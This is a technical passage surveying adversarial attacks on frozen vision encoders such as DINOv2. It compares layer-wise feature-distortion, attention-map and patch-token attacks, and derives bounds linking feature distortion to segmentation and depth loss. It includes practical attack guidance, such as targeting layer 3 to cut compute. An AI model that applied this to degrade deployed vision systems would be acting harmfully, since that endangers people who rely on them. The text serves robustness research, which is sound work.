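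An attacker can also favour some patch tokens over others. *PA-Attack* (2026) weights each patch token by the attention it receives from the class token in a middle layer. Its rationale is that many tokens are redundant, since vision-language models still work fairly well with half of them masked. This makes sense for captions, which seldom mention every part of a picture, but less sense for segmentation, where even the token for a patch of blank wall determines the labels of its own block of pixels. Weighting small objects more heavily could help, because mIoU counts a small class as much as a large one, but an attacker who doesn't know the task can't tell which classes it includes.

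### Distorting one layer at a time

The attacks described so far target the encoder's final output. Pulfer and colleagues also distorted the output of each of the twelve layers of DINOv2 ViT-S in turn, again at 40 dB on Pascal VOC. The heads read the last layer, so a distortion at layer 3 passes through nine more layers before reaching them. The table gives the mIoU after each attack and the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens at the last layer.

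| Layer attacked | Class-token attack: mIoU | Class-token attack: final class-token similarity | Patch-token attack: mIoU | Patch-token attack: final class-token similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.4 | 1 | 81.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 41.0 | 0.4 | 45.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 0.2 | 42.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 64.3 | 0.7 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 63.9 | 0.6 | 42.6 | 0.4 |
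| 7 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 44.0 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 22.1 | −0.0 | 14.1 | −0.0 |
| 12 | 19.1 | −0.8 | 11.5 | −0.3 |

The last layer is the best target for both the patch-token and class-token attacks, but the damage does not grow steadily with depth. Attacking patch tokens at layer 3 leaves an mIoU of 21.3, slightly lower than at layers 9 and 10. Of the twelve layers, the attack is least effective at layer 5, where it leaves an mIoU of 50.1. The class-token attack is also strong at layer 3 and weakest at layer 5.

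This is probably not noise. The last-layer results differ by only 0.1 from the matching figures in the token comparison, so repeated runs seem to agree closely. But the results come from one small encoder on one dataset, so layer 3 may not be special in other models.

An attacker with limited computing power might settle for targeting layer 3. This requires forward and backward passes through only the first quarter of the encoder, and still lowers mIoU by 60 points.

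The table also shows that the class token's movement is a poor guide to segmentation damage. At the last layer, the class-token attack lowers the class token's similarity to −0.8, so the token points in almost the opposite direction, and leaves 19.1 mIoU. The patch-token attack lowers the similarity only to −0.3 but leaves 11.5 mIoU. When the patch-token attack targets layers 8 to 11, the similarity is about zero each time, while mIoU ranges from 27.3 down to 14.1. An attacker who chose the attack with the lowest class-token similarity would therefore miss the one that damages segmentation most.

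Even for classification, a lower similarity doesn't reliably mean a stronger attack. Attacking the class token at layer 11 leaves the similarity near zero and accuracy at 6.2%. Attacking it at layer 12 lowers the similarity to −0.8, but accuracy rises slightly to 7.5%. Once the class token has left the region that the classifier associates with the right answer, moving it further doesn't reduce accuracy.

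Naseer and colleagues chose a middle layer for their attack in 2018, but they wanted perturbations that would work on other networks. Here the attacker has the victim's own encoder, so their choice does not contradict these results.

### Why the middle layers might be weak targets

Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why attacks on the middle layers are weak. The attack might fail to move the tokens at layer 5 far, or it might move them far in directions that layers 6 to 12 then suppress. The published figures track only the class token at the last layer, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Anyone with the code could check by recording how far the tokens move at the attacked layer.

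Later papers offer some candidate explanations, but none of them tests this pattern, so what follows is conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that later stages suppress some distortions. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) applies this idea to robot-control models in which a small network, called a projector, converts the outputs of two image encoders into inputs for a language model. The paper attacks the projector's output, arguing that an attack on the encoders' outputs can waste effort on directions that the projector weakens or removes. The same reasoning explains why the last layer is the best target in DINOv2. But it also predicts that layer 3 should be a worse target than layer 5, because a distortion there has two more layers to pass through, and layer 3 is actually the better target.

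Amplification of the distortion in later layers could help explain why attacking layer 3 works well. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) traces adversarial images through a vision transformer. The effects stay confined to a small share of neurons in layers 0 to 2, then spread during layers 3 to 8 until they involve 30–40% of neurons. This does not explain why attacking layer 4 is so much less effective, with an mIoU of 42.9 against 21.3 for layer 3.

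A third possibility involves massive activations, a handful of feature values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe them as appearing in early layers, persisting through the middle of the network and disappearing near the output. These are roughly the layers where the attack is weak. Earlier work that they summarise found that replacing these values with their averages over many inputs barely harms language models' performance, so the values behave like fixed constants.

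A very large value in a token could spoil a feature-distortion attack. Suppose a token has 384 values, one near 1,000 and the others around 1. The ordinary values together have a length of about 20, so a 2% change in the large value moves the token as far as changing every ordinary value by 100%. An attack that maximises distance may therefore mainly change the large value, even though it acts as a constant in later layers. Subtracting the mean, as Pulfer and colleagues do, removes the constant part of the large value but not its small fluctuations.

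Massive activations may also make the network itself harder to disturb. A typical neuron behaves differently on either side of a threshold, and Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough activation keeps the input far from every neuron's threshold. A small perturbation then cannot switch neurons on or off. They tested this on a very small vision transformer by setting its four largest activations to zero. The share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, compared with 38.8% when they zeroed four random activations. (Accuracy on clean images fell too, from 71.9% to 59.4%, so removing these values damages the network generally.)

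This explanation has problems. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes massive activations as a feature of larger models, not smaller ones, and the layer experiment used the smallest DINOv2. Fahradyan and colleagues did see them in a ViT-S, but they had trained that model themselves on a small dataset. *Robustness Tokens* also reports that successful attacks on DINOv2 greatly reduce the massive activations. If reducing them helps an attack succeed, then targeting them in the middle layers shouldn't be a waste.

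### Attacking the attention map

Instead of distorting the tokens, an attacker can distort the weights with which the encoder mixes them. In each layer, every token produces a query vector and a key vector. The encoder compares each query with all the keys and turns the results into an attention map:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d_k$ is their length. Row $r$ of $A$ gives the share of information that token $r$ takes from each token, and these shares add up to 1. A layer computes several such maps in parallel.

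Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, store the attention maps of the clean image and multiply them, entry by entry, with the maps of the perturbed image:

$$L_{\text{atn}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{h}\,\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}A_h^{\text{clean}}(i,j)\;A_h^{\text{adv}}(i,j)$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention maps in the layer, and $i$ and $j$ run over the $n$ patch tokens, so the class token's row and column are excluded. The attacker minimises this quantity, which is large when attention for the perturbed image falls in the same places as for the clean image.

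Suppose a token divides its attention among three patches as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the perturbation leaves these weights unchanged, the row contributes 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Spreading the attention evenly lowers this to 0.33, and reversing it to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) lowers it to 0.18. The attack therefore pushes each token to take its information from patches that had received little of its attention. It could also succeed by making every patch token attend only to the class token, because the formula leaves that column out.

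Unlike a feature distance, this loss generally has a non-zero gradient at the clean image, so the attack does not need a random start. Silva and colleagues use the last layer. They say earlier layers worked slightly worse in preliminary tests but give no figures, so it is unclear whether attention attacks have the same weak spot in the middle layers.

Attention attacks and feature attacks overlap. The encoder computes queries and keys from the tokens that enter a layer, so an attack can change the last attention map only by changing the tokens that leave the layer before it. An attention attack is therefore also a feature distortion, but it counts only changes that affect the queries and keys. Feature attacks can also change attention. In example attention maps examined by Pulfer and colleagues, the class token's attention had visibly shifted after a feature attack.

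### The sign of the embedding term

Silva and colleagues combine the attention loss with the ℓ2 distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings, their word for the encoder's features:

$$L_{\text{comb}}=\alpha L_{\text{atn}}+\beta L_{\text{emb}},\qquad L_{\text{emb}}=\|E^{\text{clean}}-E^{\text{adv}}\|_2$$

The attack sets α to 1 and recomputes β at every iteration as $|L_{\text{atn}}/L_{\text{emb}}|$, which gives the two terms equal size. It runs for 250 iterations using a version of Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel.

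The attack cannot have been run as printed. The paper minimises the combined loss by descending its gradient, with positive weights on both terms, but minimising a distance pulls the perturbed features back towards the clean ones. With the embedding term alone, the optimal perturbation would be zero.

The embedding term cannot be protecting the clean features, because adding it makes the attention attack stronger. On ImageNetV2 photographs, with a ViT-B/16 classifier and a budget of 2/255, the attention term alone fools the classifier 86.4% of the time, the embedding term alone 97.9%, and the two combined 98.4%.

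The code presumably either subtracts the distance, which corrects the formula to $\alpha L_{\text{atn}}-\beta L_{\text{emb}}$, or uses a dot product, since the text at one point describes minimising the dot product between clean and adversarial embeddings. These are different attacks, because shrinking a feature vector towards zero lowers the dot product without changing the vector's direction. A re-implementation should also start from a small random perturbation, because β involves a division by zero at the clean image.

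### Is attention the better target for dense prediction?

Silva and colleagues conclude that attacking attention works better against fine-grained tasks such as segmentation, depth estimation and captioning, while attacking embeddings works better against classification and retrieval. They reason that dense tasks depend on spatial relations between pixels, which attention governs.

They compare their attacks with SegPGD and DepthPGD on two sizes of DINOv2. The clean and task-specific figures match those published by Kowalczuk and colleagues, whom they credit for the task-specific attacks. They discuss EmbedAttack, which comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues' paper, in their review of earlier work but leave it out of their tables. The table below includes it. All attacks use a budget of 8/255, with ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, for segmentation and NYU-Depth for depth.

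| Attack | ADE20K mIoU, ViT-S | ADE20K mIoU, ViT-B | Depth RMSE, ViT-S | Depth RMSE, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SegPGD or DepthPGD (task-specific) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Attention (Silva and colleagues) | 0.008 | 0.010 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Embedding (Silva and colleagues) | 0.026 | 0.044 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Combined (Silva and colleagues) | 0.008 | 0.009 | 1.46 | 1.34 |
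| EmbedAttack (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.29 |

The attention attack and EmbedAttack both beat the paper's own embedding attack in all four columns, but the attention attack has no consistent advantage over EmbedAttack. EmbedAttack does more damage to depth estimation on ViT-S, and the attention attack does more on ViT-B. For segmentation, the two are too close to separate on ViT-S, because 0.01 is a rounded figure, and EmbedAttack is slightly ahead on ViT-B. EmbedAttack takes 20 steps, compared with 250 for the attention attack.

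The most likely explanation for the paper's own embedding attack being weaker is the choice of token. Kowalczuk and colleagues distort the patch tokens when they attack dense tasks. Silva and colleagues don't specify which tokens their embedding includes, but they contrast dense tasks with tasks that compress an image into a single latent vector, which sounds like the class token. Their attention loss covers only the patches. If the embedding is the class token, their experiment compares patches with the class token as well as attention with features.

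The other tasks fit this reading. The embedding attack did better on classification, which usually relies on a single vector for the whole image, while the attention attack did better on captions. It lowered CIDEr from 1.29 to 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the embedding attack. Mei and colleagues saw a similar gap in captions between patch tokens and the class token, without an attention attack. These results don't prove the explanation, since a dot-product objective or the different optimiser could also have weakened the embedding attack.

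The segmentation scores could not have settled the matter anyway. ADE20K has 150 classes, so a change of 0.3 in a single class's score would account for the gap between 0.008 and 0.010. Every attack except the paper's own embedding attack reduced the output to near-total failure, so a fair comparison would need a budget small enough to leave some of the segmentation intact. Kowalczuk and colleagues also trained their own heads, and Silva and colleagues may have used different ones, in which case small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

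Depth leaves more room for a difference to show, since no label-free attack in the table comes close to DepthPGD, and even DepthPGD is far from the limit. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) maximised RMSE directly on DINOv2 ViT-S, raising it from 0.55 to 6.41 with a budget of only 3/255. It used a different depth head, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap to DepthPGD is many times larger than any difference between attacking attention and attacking patch tokens.

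## How feature distortion relates to task loss: bounds and counterexamples

An attack with no task in its objective still damages segmentation and depth estimation. A simple inequality partly explains why: with a linear head, the size of the change in the features puts an upper bound on how much the task loss can increase. But the inequality gives no lower bound, and it is easy to construct cases where the features change a lot and the prediction stays correct.

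### The bound for a linear head

Write $z=f(x)$ for the clean features and $\Delta z=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for the change. A linear head $W$ has one row $W_i$ per class, and the score of class $i$ changes by $W_i\cdot\Delta z$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|W_i\cdot\Delta z|\le\|W_i\|\,\|\Delta z\|$$

with equality only when the features move exactly along $W_i$.

The next step requires a loss that does not react too sharply to the scores. A loss is $C$-Lipschitz if a change in the scores never changes the loss by more than $C$ times as much. For cross-entropy, $C$ is 2 if the size of a change means the largest change to any one score. In the worst case the correct class loses some amount and every other class gains the same amount, which opens a gap of twice that size. Combining the two steps gives

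$$\ell(W(z+\Delta z),y)-\ell(Wz,y)\;\le\;2\,\max_i\|W_i\|\;\|\Delta z\|$$

If the longest row has length 0.5 and the features move by 3, cross-entropy can rise by at most 3.

A similar calculation works for the label itself. The lead of the predicted class $y$ over class $j$ changes by at most $\|W_y-W_j\|\,\|\Delta z\|$, so the label cannot change while

$$\|\Delta z\|<\min_{j\ne y}\frac{(W_y-W_j)\cdot z}{\|W_y-W_j\|}$$

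The right-hand side is the distance from $z$ to the nearest decision boundary in feature space. This bound is tighter than the bound on the loss because it depends only on the differences between rows of $W$. Adding the same vector to every row changes neither these differences nor the predictions, but it can lengthen the rows and so inflate the loss bound.

### From one vector to a map of pixels

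A segmentation system interpolates between patch scores, so the scores at pixel $p$ are a weighted average $\sum_k a_{pk}Wz_k$, where $z_k$ is the token of patch $k$. With bilinear interpolation the weights $a_{pk}$ are never negative, add up to 1 and involve at most four patches. Each patch also gets the same total weight over the whole image. Averaging the loss over all pixels therefore gives

$$\text{rise in mean pixel loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_i\|W_i\|\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\Delta z_k\|$$

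(Bicubic interpolation has some negative weights, which makes the constant slightly larger.)

The bound depends on the average distance that the tokens move, but EmbedAttack maximises the total distance $D=\sqrt{\sum_k\|\Delta z_k\|^2}$. For a given $D$, the average is at most $D/\sqrt N$, reached only if all tokens move equally far. On a 32×32 grid, the average is $D/32$ if the distortion is spread evenly and $D/1024$ if it is all in one token.

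Interpolation also protects pixels near the edges of a patch. Where four patches meet, a pixel gets a quarter of its score from each, so if one patch's score changes by 4 and the others don't change, the pixel's score changes by 1. If the scores of two neighbouring patches change by opposite amounts, the score of a pixel midway between them may not change.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned the basic bound into a statement about whole datasets. Their lemma assumes a linear head and a $C$-Lipschitz loss, and holds for any $n$ labelled images:

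$$\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ell\big(Wf(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)-\ell\big(Wf(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]}{L(W)\,C}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2$$

They call the right-hand side the adversarial sensitivity score. Estimating it requires images but no labels or head, and is done by running a feature-distortion attack on each image. For cross-entropy, $L(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. For losses that are Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, it is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

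A companion theorem extends this bound from $n$ images to the distribution they come from. It also assumes that the images are independent and that the loss never exceeds some value $C_2$. The extended bound adds the term $C_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$ and holds with probability at least $1-\rho$. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 1.4% of $C_2$.

To test the lemma, Nern and colleagues froze two convolutional encoders, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, and trained linear classification heads on them. They attacked the features and the cross-entropy loss separately with 20 steps of PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The "allowed" column below gives the bound calculated from their published figures.

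| Encoder → task | Sensitivity score | Loss rise allowed | Loss rise measured | Accuracy under attack | Images inside the safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 19.4 | 0.80 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel scenes | 1.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 60 | 4.14 | 16% | 0.1% |
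| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 213 | 9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet → Intel scenes | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound holds in every case, but it is 12 to 55 times the actual rise in loss. The score still ranks the three tasks correctly for the ImageNet encoder, and for the CIFAR-100 encoder it only swaps two tasks whose scores are nearly equal. Scores aren't comparable across encoders. The ImageNet encoder has the smallest loss rise in the table at a score of 2.75, while the CIFAR-100 encoder has a larger rise at a score of 0.98. The attack budgets differ between the two encoders, and the feature scales may too.

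The last column counts images whose features move less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. All of them kept their labels under attack, as the theory requires, but so did many images whose features moved farther. This check is weaker than a proof because PGD finds a large feature change but not necessarily the largest, so the true sensitivity score may be higher than the measured one.

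The lemma suggests that the loss should rise less for a head with smaller weights. Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, which cut the length of the longest row from 4.4 to 2.1 on the first task in the table, and the loss rise fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This may overstate the improvement, because halving every weight halves every score and makes the model less confident, which can shrink the loss gap even if the attack changes just as many predicted labels.

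The score is most useful in practice as a warning before anyone trains a head. The ImageNet encoder scores 1.27 on ImageNet photographs but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothes had to be enlarged from 28×28 to 256×256, and it lost its robustness on that dataset. The warning applies only to frozen encoders, since the score had no predictive value once Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder.

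Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) propose a family of other label-free measures in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*. They find that no encoder is best on all of them, so the ranking of encoders depends partly on the measure used.

### Measuring distortion in units of noise

Halving every feature and doubling every weight in the head halves the sensitivity score but leaves the predictions unchanged. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) point out in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* that an encoder trained to keep its ℓ2 feature distances small could "cheat" by shrinking its features.

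Their solution is an encoder with built-in randomness. For each image it outputs a Gaussian distribution $p(z|x)$, and the head reads a random sample from it. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their bound on the loss under attack is

$$\text{adversarial loss}\;\le\;\text{clean training loss}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]}$$

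where $x'$ ranges over the permitted perturbations of $x$. The last term contains no label and no head, so a developer can minimise it during pre-training. The bound assumes that the distributions for different images cover the same set of feature values, which is true of Gaussians, and that the head's loss never exceeds $M$.

Nguyen and colleagues enforce the cap by giving each class a minimum probability of $e^{-M}$. Their example of $M=3$ sets this minimum at about 0.05. The minimums can't add up to more than 1, so $M$ must exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. $M=3$ is therefore too small for Pascal VOC, whose 21 classes require more than 3.04, and for ADE20K, whose 150 classes require more than 5.01.

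A special case makes the formula easier to read. If both distributions have the same standard deviation σ in every direction and their means differ by $\Delta\mu$, the KL divergence is $\|\Delta\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$. For a single image the extra term is then

$$\frac{M\,\|\Delta\mu\|}{2\sigma}$$

This measures feature distance in units of the encoder's own noise. Shrinking the features also shrinks the noise, so it doesn't lower the bound. But once the mean has moved by 2σ, the extra term equals $M$, the maximum possible loss, and the bound becomes vacuous. An encoder like DINOv2 is deterministic, so σ is zero and any change in the features makes the bound vacuous.

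The idea worked moderately well as a training method. Nguyen and colleagues added the KL term to SimCLR and trained classifiers on the result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 42.6%, compared with 0.6% for plain SimCLR and 40.3% for RoCL, an earlier method that trains adversarially on SimCLR's own loss. On ImageNet at 2/255, it was 25.7%, compared with 23.2% for RoCL. These tests show that lowering the term helps, but they don't measure how close the bound is to the real loss.

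### A bound through the contrastive loss

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, connect the downstream loss to a quantity that developers already use in training. The adversarial contrastive loss is low when an image's attacked features stay similar to its own clean features and unlike those of $m$ other images. With $s_0$ the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ the similarities to the other images,

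$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb E\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s_j/\tau}}\right]$$

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. This is the version in the proof; the definition in the main text leaves $s_0$ out of the denominator. Their theorem assumes that the head's loss is $K$-Lipschitz in the features and concludes that

$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;K\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(m+1)-L_{\text{con}}\big)}$$

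The proof starts from the basic bound that the loss rises by at most $K$ times the expected feature distance. It then treats the features as having length 1, so distance can be expressed through cosine similarity, and estimates the average similarity from $L_{\text{con}}$. This estimate is safe if the average of all the similarities isn't negative, which is usually true, but the assumptions don't guarantee it. If the head takes features of varying length, changes in length can also raise the loss, and cosine similarity doesn't measure those changes.

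Bounding the task loss through the contrastive loss makes the bound looser. For example, suppose an encoder's features don't move at all under attack, and it places 1,000 other images at right angles to the attacked one. The true rise in task loss is zero, but the theorem still allows a rise of $0.79K$ at a temperature of 0.1 and $0.08K$ at 0.5. When the feature distance can be measured directly, it is better to use that.

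Liu and colleagues tested the idea with an auto-encoder that rebuilds each image before it reaches a frozen encoder. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, raising the weight of the contrastive term from 0.1 to 1 to 10 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 34.7% to 77.4% and then 80.3%, the direction the theorem predicts. The exact figures should be treated with caution because accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 was 40.3% under PGD but 66.1% under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is normally stronger than PGD.

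### Upper bounds help the defender

These results all give upper bounds on the increase in loss. Suppose a defender could prove that no permitted perturbation moves the features by more than 0.1. Cross-entropy could then rise by at most 0.2 for any linear head whose weight matrix has no row longer than 1, whatever its task. An attacker who moves the features by 50 knows only that the loss for such a head can rise by at most 100, and it may instead stay the same or fall.

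The defender's guarantee also requires the classifier head to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. Liu and colleagues construct a case where the pre-processing causes very little distortion but the classifier is still useless under attack. Their auto-encoder returns each image unchanged, so its output moves no further than the pixels do, and the classifier is confident at each clean image but wrong everywhere else nearby. This violates the Lipschitz condition because the head's output changes sharply with a tiny change in input. A linear head with modest weights can't change that sharply, though a deeper head could come closer.

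The bounds also cover only the rise in loss. An encoder that returns the same features for every image has zero distortion but is useless. Nguyen and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε of both, and training an encoder too hard against distortion will pull the features of both images towards those of the midpoint.

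The same inequality gives a guarantee to an attacker who matches features instead of pushing them away. In the threat-image attack of Lei and colleagues, a linear head must give the attacked image and the threat image the same label if the distance between their features is smaller than the distance from the threat image's features to the nearest decision boundary. The attacker can't calculate the boundary distance without the head, but a closer match meets this condition for more heads.

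### A large distortion that changes nothing

A two-pixel example shows how a feature-distortion attack can fail to change the prediction. Suppose the encoder has Jacobian $J=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, so it triples any change to the first pixel and preserves any change to the second. The attacker may change the image by at most 1 in ℓ2 norm. The head chooses between two classes using the weights $w=(0.1,\,1)$, and the correct class leads by 0.5.

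A change δ moves the features by $J\delta$ and the margin by $w\cdot J\delta$. The features move farthest when the attacker changes only the first pixel, whereas the margin falls most when δ is $-J^{\top}w=-(0.3,\,1)$, scaled to length 1.

| Change to the image | Change in the features | Feature distance | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), best for distance | (−3, 0) | 3 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0), best for distance | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.8 |
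| (−0.29, −0.96), best for the task | (−0.86, −0.96) | 1.29 | −0.54 |

The feature-distortion attack moves the features more than twice as far as the task-specific attack, but it changes the margin by only 0.3 and does not change the label. The task-specific attack changes the margin by 1.04, which flips the label. The nearest decision boundary is 0.5 away in feature space. The feature-distortion attack moves the features six times that distance, but almost parallel to the boundary.

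The first two rows distort the features equally, yet one lowers the margin and the other raises it, so an attacker who sees only the distance can't tell them apart. This happens with any encoder that behaves linearly over the budget, because $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ change the features by the same amount in opposite directions. If one lowers the margin between two classes, the other raises it. Which one PGD finds depends on its random start. Running the attack again and keeping the larger distance doesn't help, because the distances are equal, but an attacker who can submit two images could submit both.

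The ℓ2 budget makes this example more extreme than a typical image attack. With a per-pixel cap of 1 instead, the attacker can change the second pixel without reducing the change to the first. The four perturbations (±1, ±1) then all maximize the distance, and two of them flip the label.

### Directions that a head ignores

Real encoders return many more features than a head uses for any one decision. A 21-class linear head on the largest DINOv2 takes 1,536 features as input, but only differences between class scores affect the label, and 21 rows have at most 20 independent differences. Movement in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 1,516, has no effect on the label. If the attack moved the features in a random direction, only about 11% of the movement's length would lie in the directions that affect the label. With two classes it would be under 3%, and with the 150 classes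 of ADE20K about 31%.

But attacks don't move features at random. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* relies on an encoder placing similar images close together and far from other categories, so an image pushed out of its neighbourhood should end up with the wrong label. By this reasoning, the directions in which an encoder responds most strongly may well be ones that heads use. The same paper warns that fine-tuning the model moves the boundaries between categories, and fooling the original encoder may then barely affect the task.

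Nern and colleagues found in one experiment that heads on the same encoder can differ widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. They trained a small network on pictures of simple shapes to predict the shape's orientation, then trained four linear heads on its features, each predicting one number. At a budget of 16/255, the features moved by 23.8 on average, a figure that applies to every head because all four shared the same images and encoder. The rise in loss, divided by the length of the head's weight vector, was 3.32 for the shape's scale, 2.95 and 2.02 for its vertical and horizontal position, and 1.20 for its orientation. For a head with a single output, this figure is roughly how far an attack can push the features along the one direction that affects the output, here 5% to 14% of the distance that a feature-distortion attack reaches. These are the best results of attacks on each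 task, so an attack that uses only the features should do no better.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training the head to avoid a vulnerable encoder's weak directions can protect it, using CIFAR-10 and attacks at 8/255. With an ordinary ResNet-18 encoder and an ordinary linear head, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 0.1% under attack. Training the head adversarially raised accuracy under attack only to 10.9%, and lowered accuracy on clean images to 47.7%. An adversarially trained encoder with an ordinary head had 42.9% accuracy under attack. So for ten classes, the ordinary encoder had hardly any safe directions for the head to use.

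A linear head may be easier to make robust when there are fewer classes. In two-class tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarially training the linear head on a frozen ViT-MAE raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 19.1% to 65.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. But with another encoder, accuracy under attack was 0% after the same procedure.

Xing and colleagues also have a theoretical result for two-layer networks that attributes the weakness to the encoder. They model an image as a mixture of features, about $k$ of which are active at once. If each hidden unit responds to a single feature, an attack raises an ordinary head's loss in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt k$. Other encoders do equally well on clean pre-training data, but an attack raises the head's loss far more because their units mix features, which lets the attack act through features that are absent from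 the image.

### Distortion concentrated in a few patches

An attack on segmentation can also waste distortion by moving one token further than needed to change its patch's label. Suppose an attack can move four tokens by distances of either (10, 0, 0, 0) or (4, 4, 4, 4). Maximising ℓ2 distance favours the first option, because its sum of squares is 100 rather than 64. But if a patch's label changes once its token has moved by 3, the first option changes only one label, while the second changes all four.

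The basic bound ranks the two choices correctly here because it depends on the average movement, which is 2.5 for the first and 4 for the second. An attacker could maximise that average directly. Another remedy is to compute the cosine similarity for each token and average the results, since no token's similarity can fall below −1 however far it moves.

### Why many classes help an attacker who can't see the head

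The next two arguments are based on reasoning rather than measurement. With two classes, half of all directions lead away from the boundary, so even a very large displacement in a random direction flips the label at most half the time. More classes add more boundaries, and a displacement that avoids one may cross another. If the features move so far that the clean scores no longer matter and every class is equally likely to score highest, the label stays correct half the time with two classes, 4.8% of the time with 21 and 0.7% with 150.

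This fits the Imagenette results of Pulfer and colleagues, where the centred attack reduced accuracy on every encoder to below the 10% expected by chance.

Results far below chance also make sense, because that attack tries to reverse the centred feature vector rather than push it in a random direction. If it reached a centred cosine similarity of −1, a linear head with no constant terms (after centring) would reverse the sign of every class score, and the highest-scoring class would become the lowest. The label would then be certain to change, which no ℓ2 distance can guarantee, however large.

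### Why depth is different

Depth estimation has no decision boundaries. If a linear head outputs a single number and the clean prediction is accurate, the error after the attack is about $|w\cdot\Delta z|$. The error is therefore the same for $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, and even a small change in the prediction adds to it.

However, the size of the change in the model's output matters much more in depth estimation than in segmentation. Suppose a pixel's label flips once its margin has fallen by 1, and that a task-specific attack lowers the margin by 10 while a feature-distortion attack lowers it by 1.5. Both flip the label, so their mIoU is the same. If the same changes are applied to a depth prediction, the errors are 10 and 1.5. The feature-distortion attack therefore causes only 15% as much error, a difference that RMSE captures. This would explain why label-free attacks matched SegPGD on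 ADE20K but fell well short of DepthPGD.

Real depth heads are more complex than this. The one in *DINOv2* scores 256 depth intervals, so its error can't exceed the range those intervals cover.

### Does distance predict damage on individual images?

No study seems to have plotted feature distance against task loss for individual images. Nern and colleagues come closest, but their test of the safe distance gives only a yes-or-no result for each image, and they compare scores with losses using dataset averages.

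The layer-by-layer results of Pulfer and colleagues allow a rough comparison of feature distortion and task loss across attacks. Among their twelve class-token attacks, smaller changes to the final class token go with higher mIoU, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation is 0.90 for the twelve patch-token attacks. Both correlations are computed from dataset averages. The change in the class token is misleading mainly when comparing class-token attacks with patch-token attacks.

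Individual images would probably show a weaker relationship, because they start at different distances from a decision boundary. Moving the features by 3 may change the prediction for an image near the boundary but not for one far from it. Feature distance divided by distance to the boundary should be a better predictor, but an attacker without the head can measure only the feature distance.

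## Measured damage to segmentation and depth estimation

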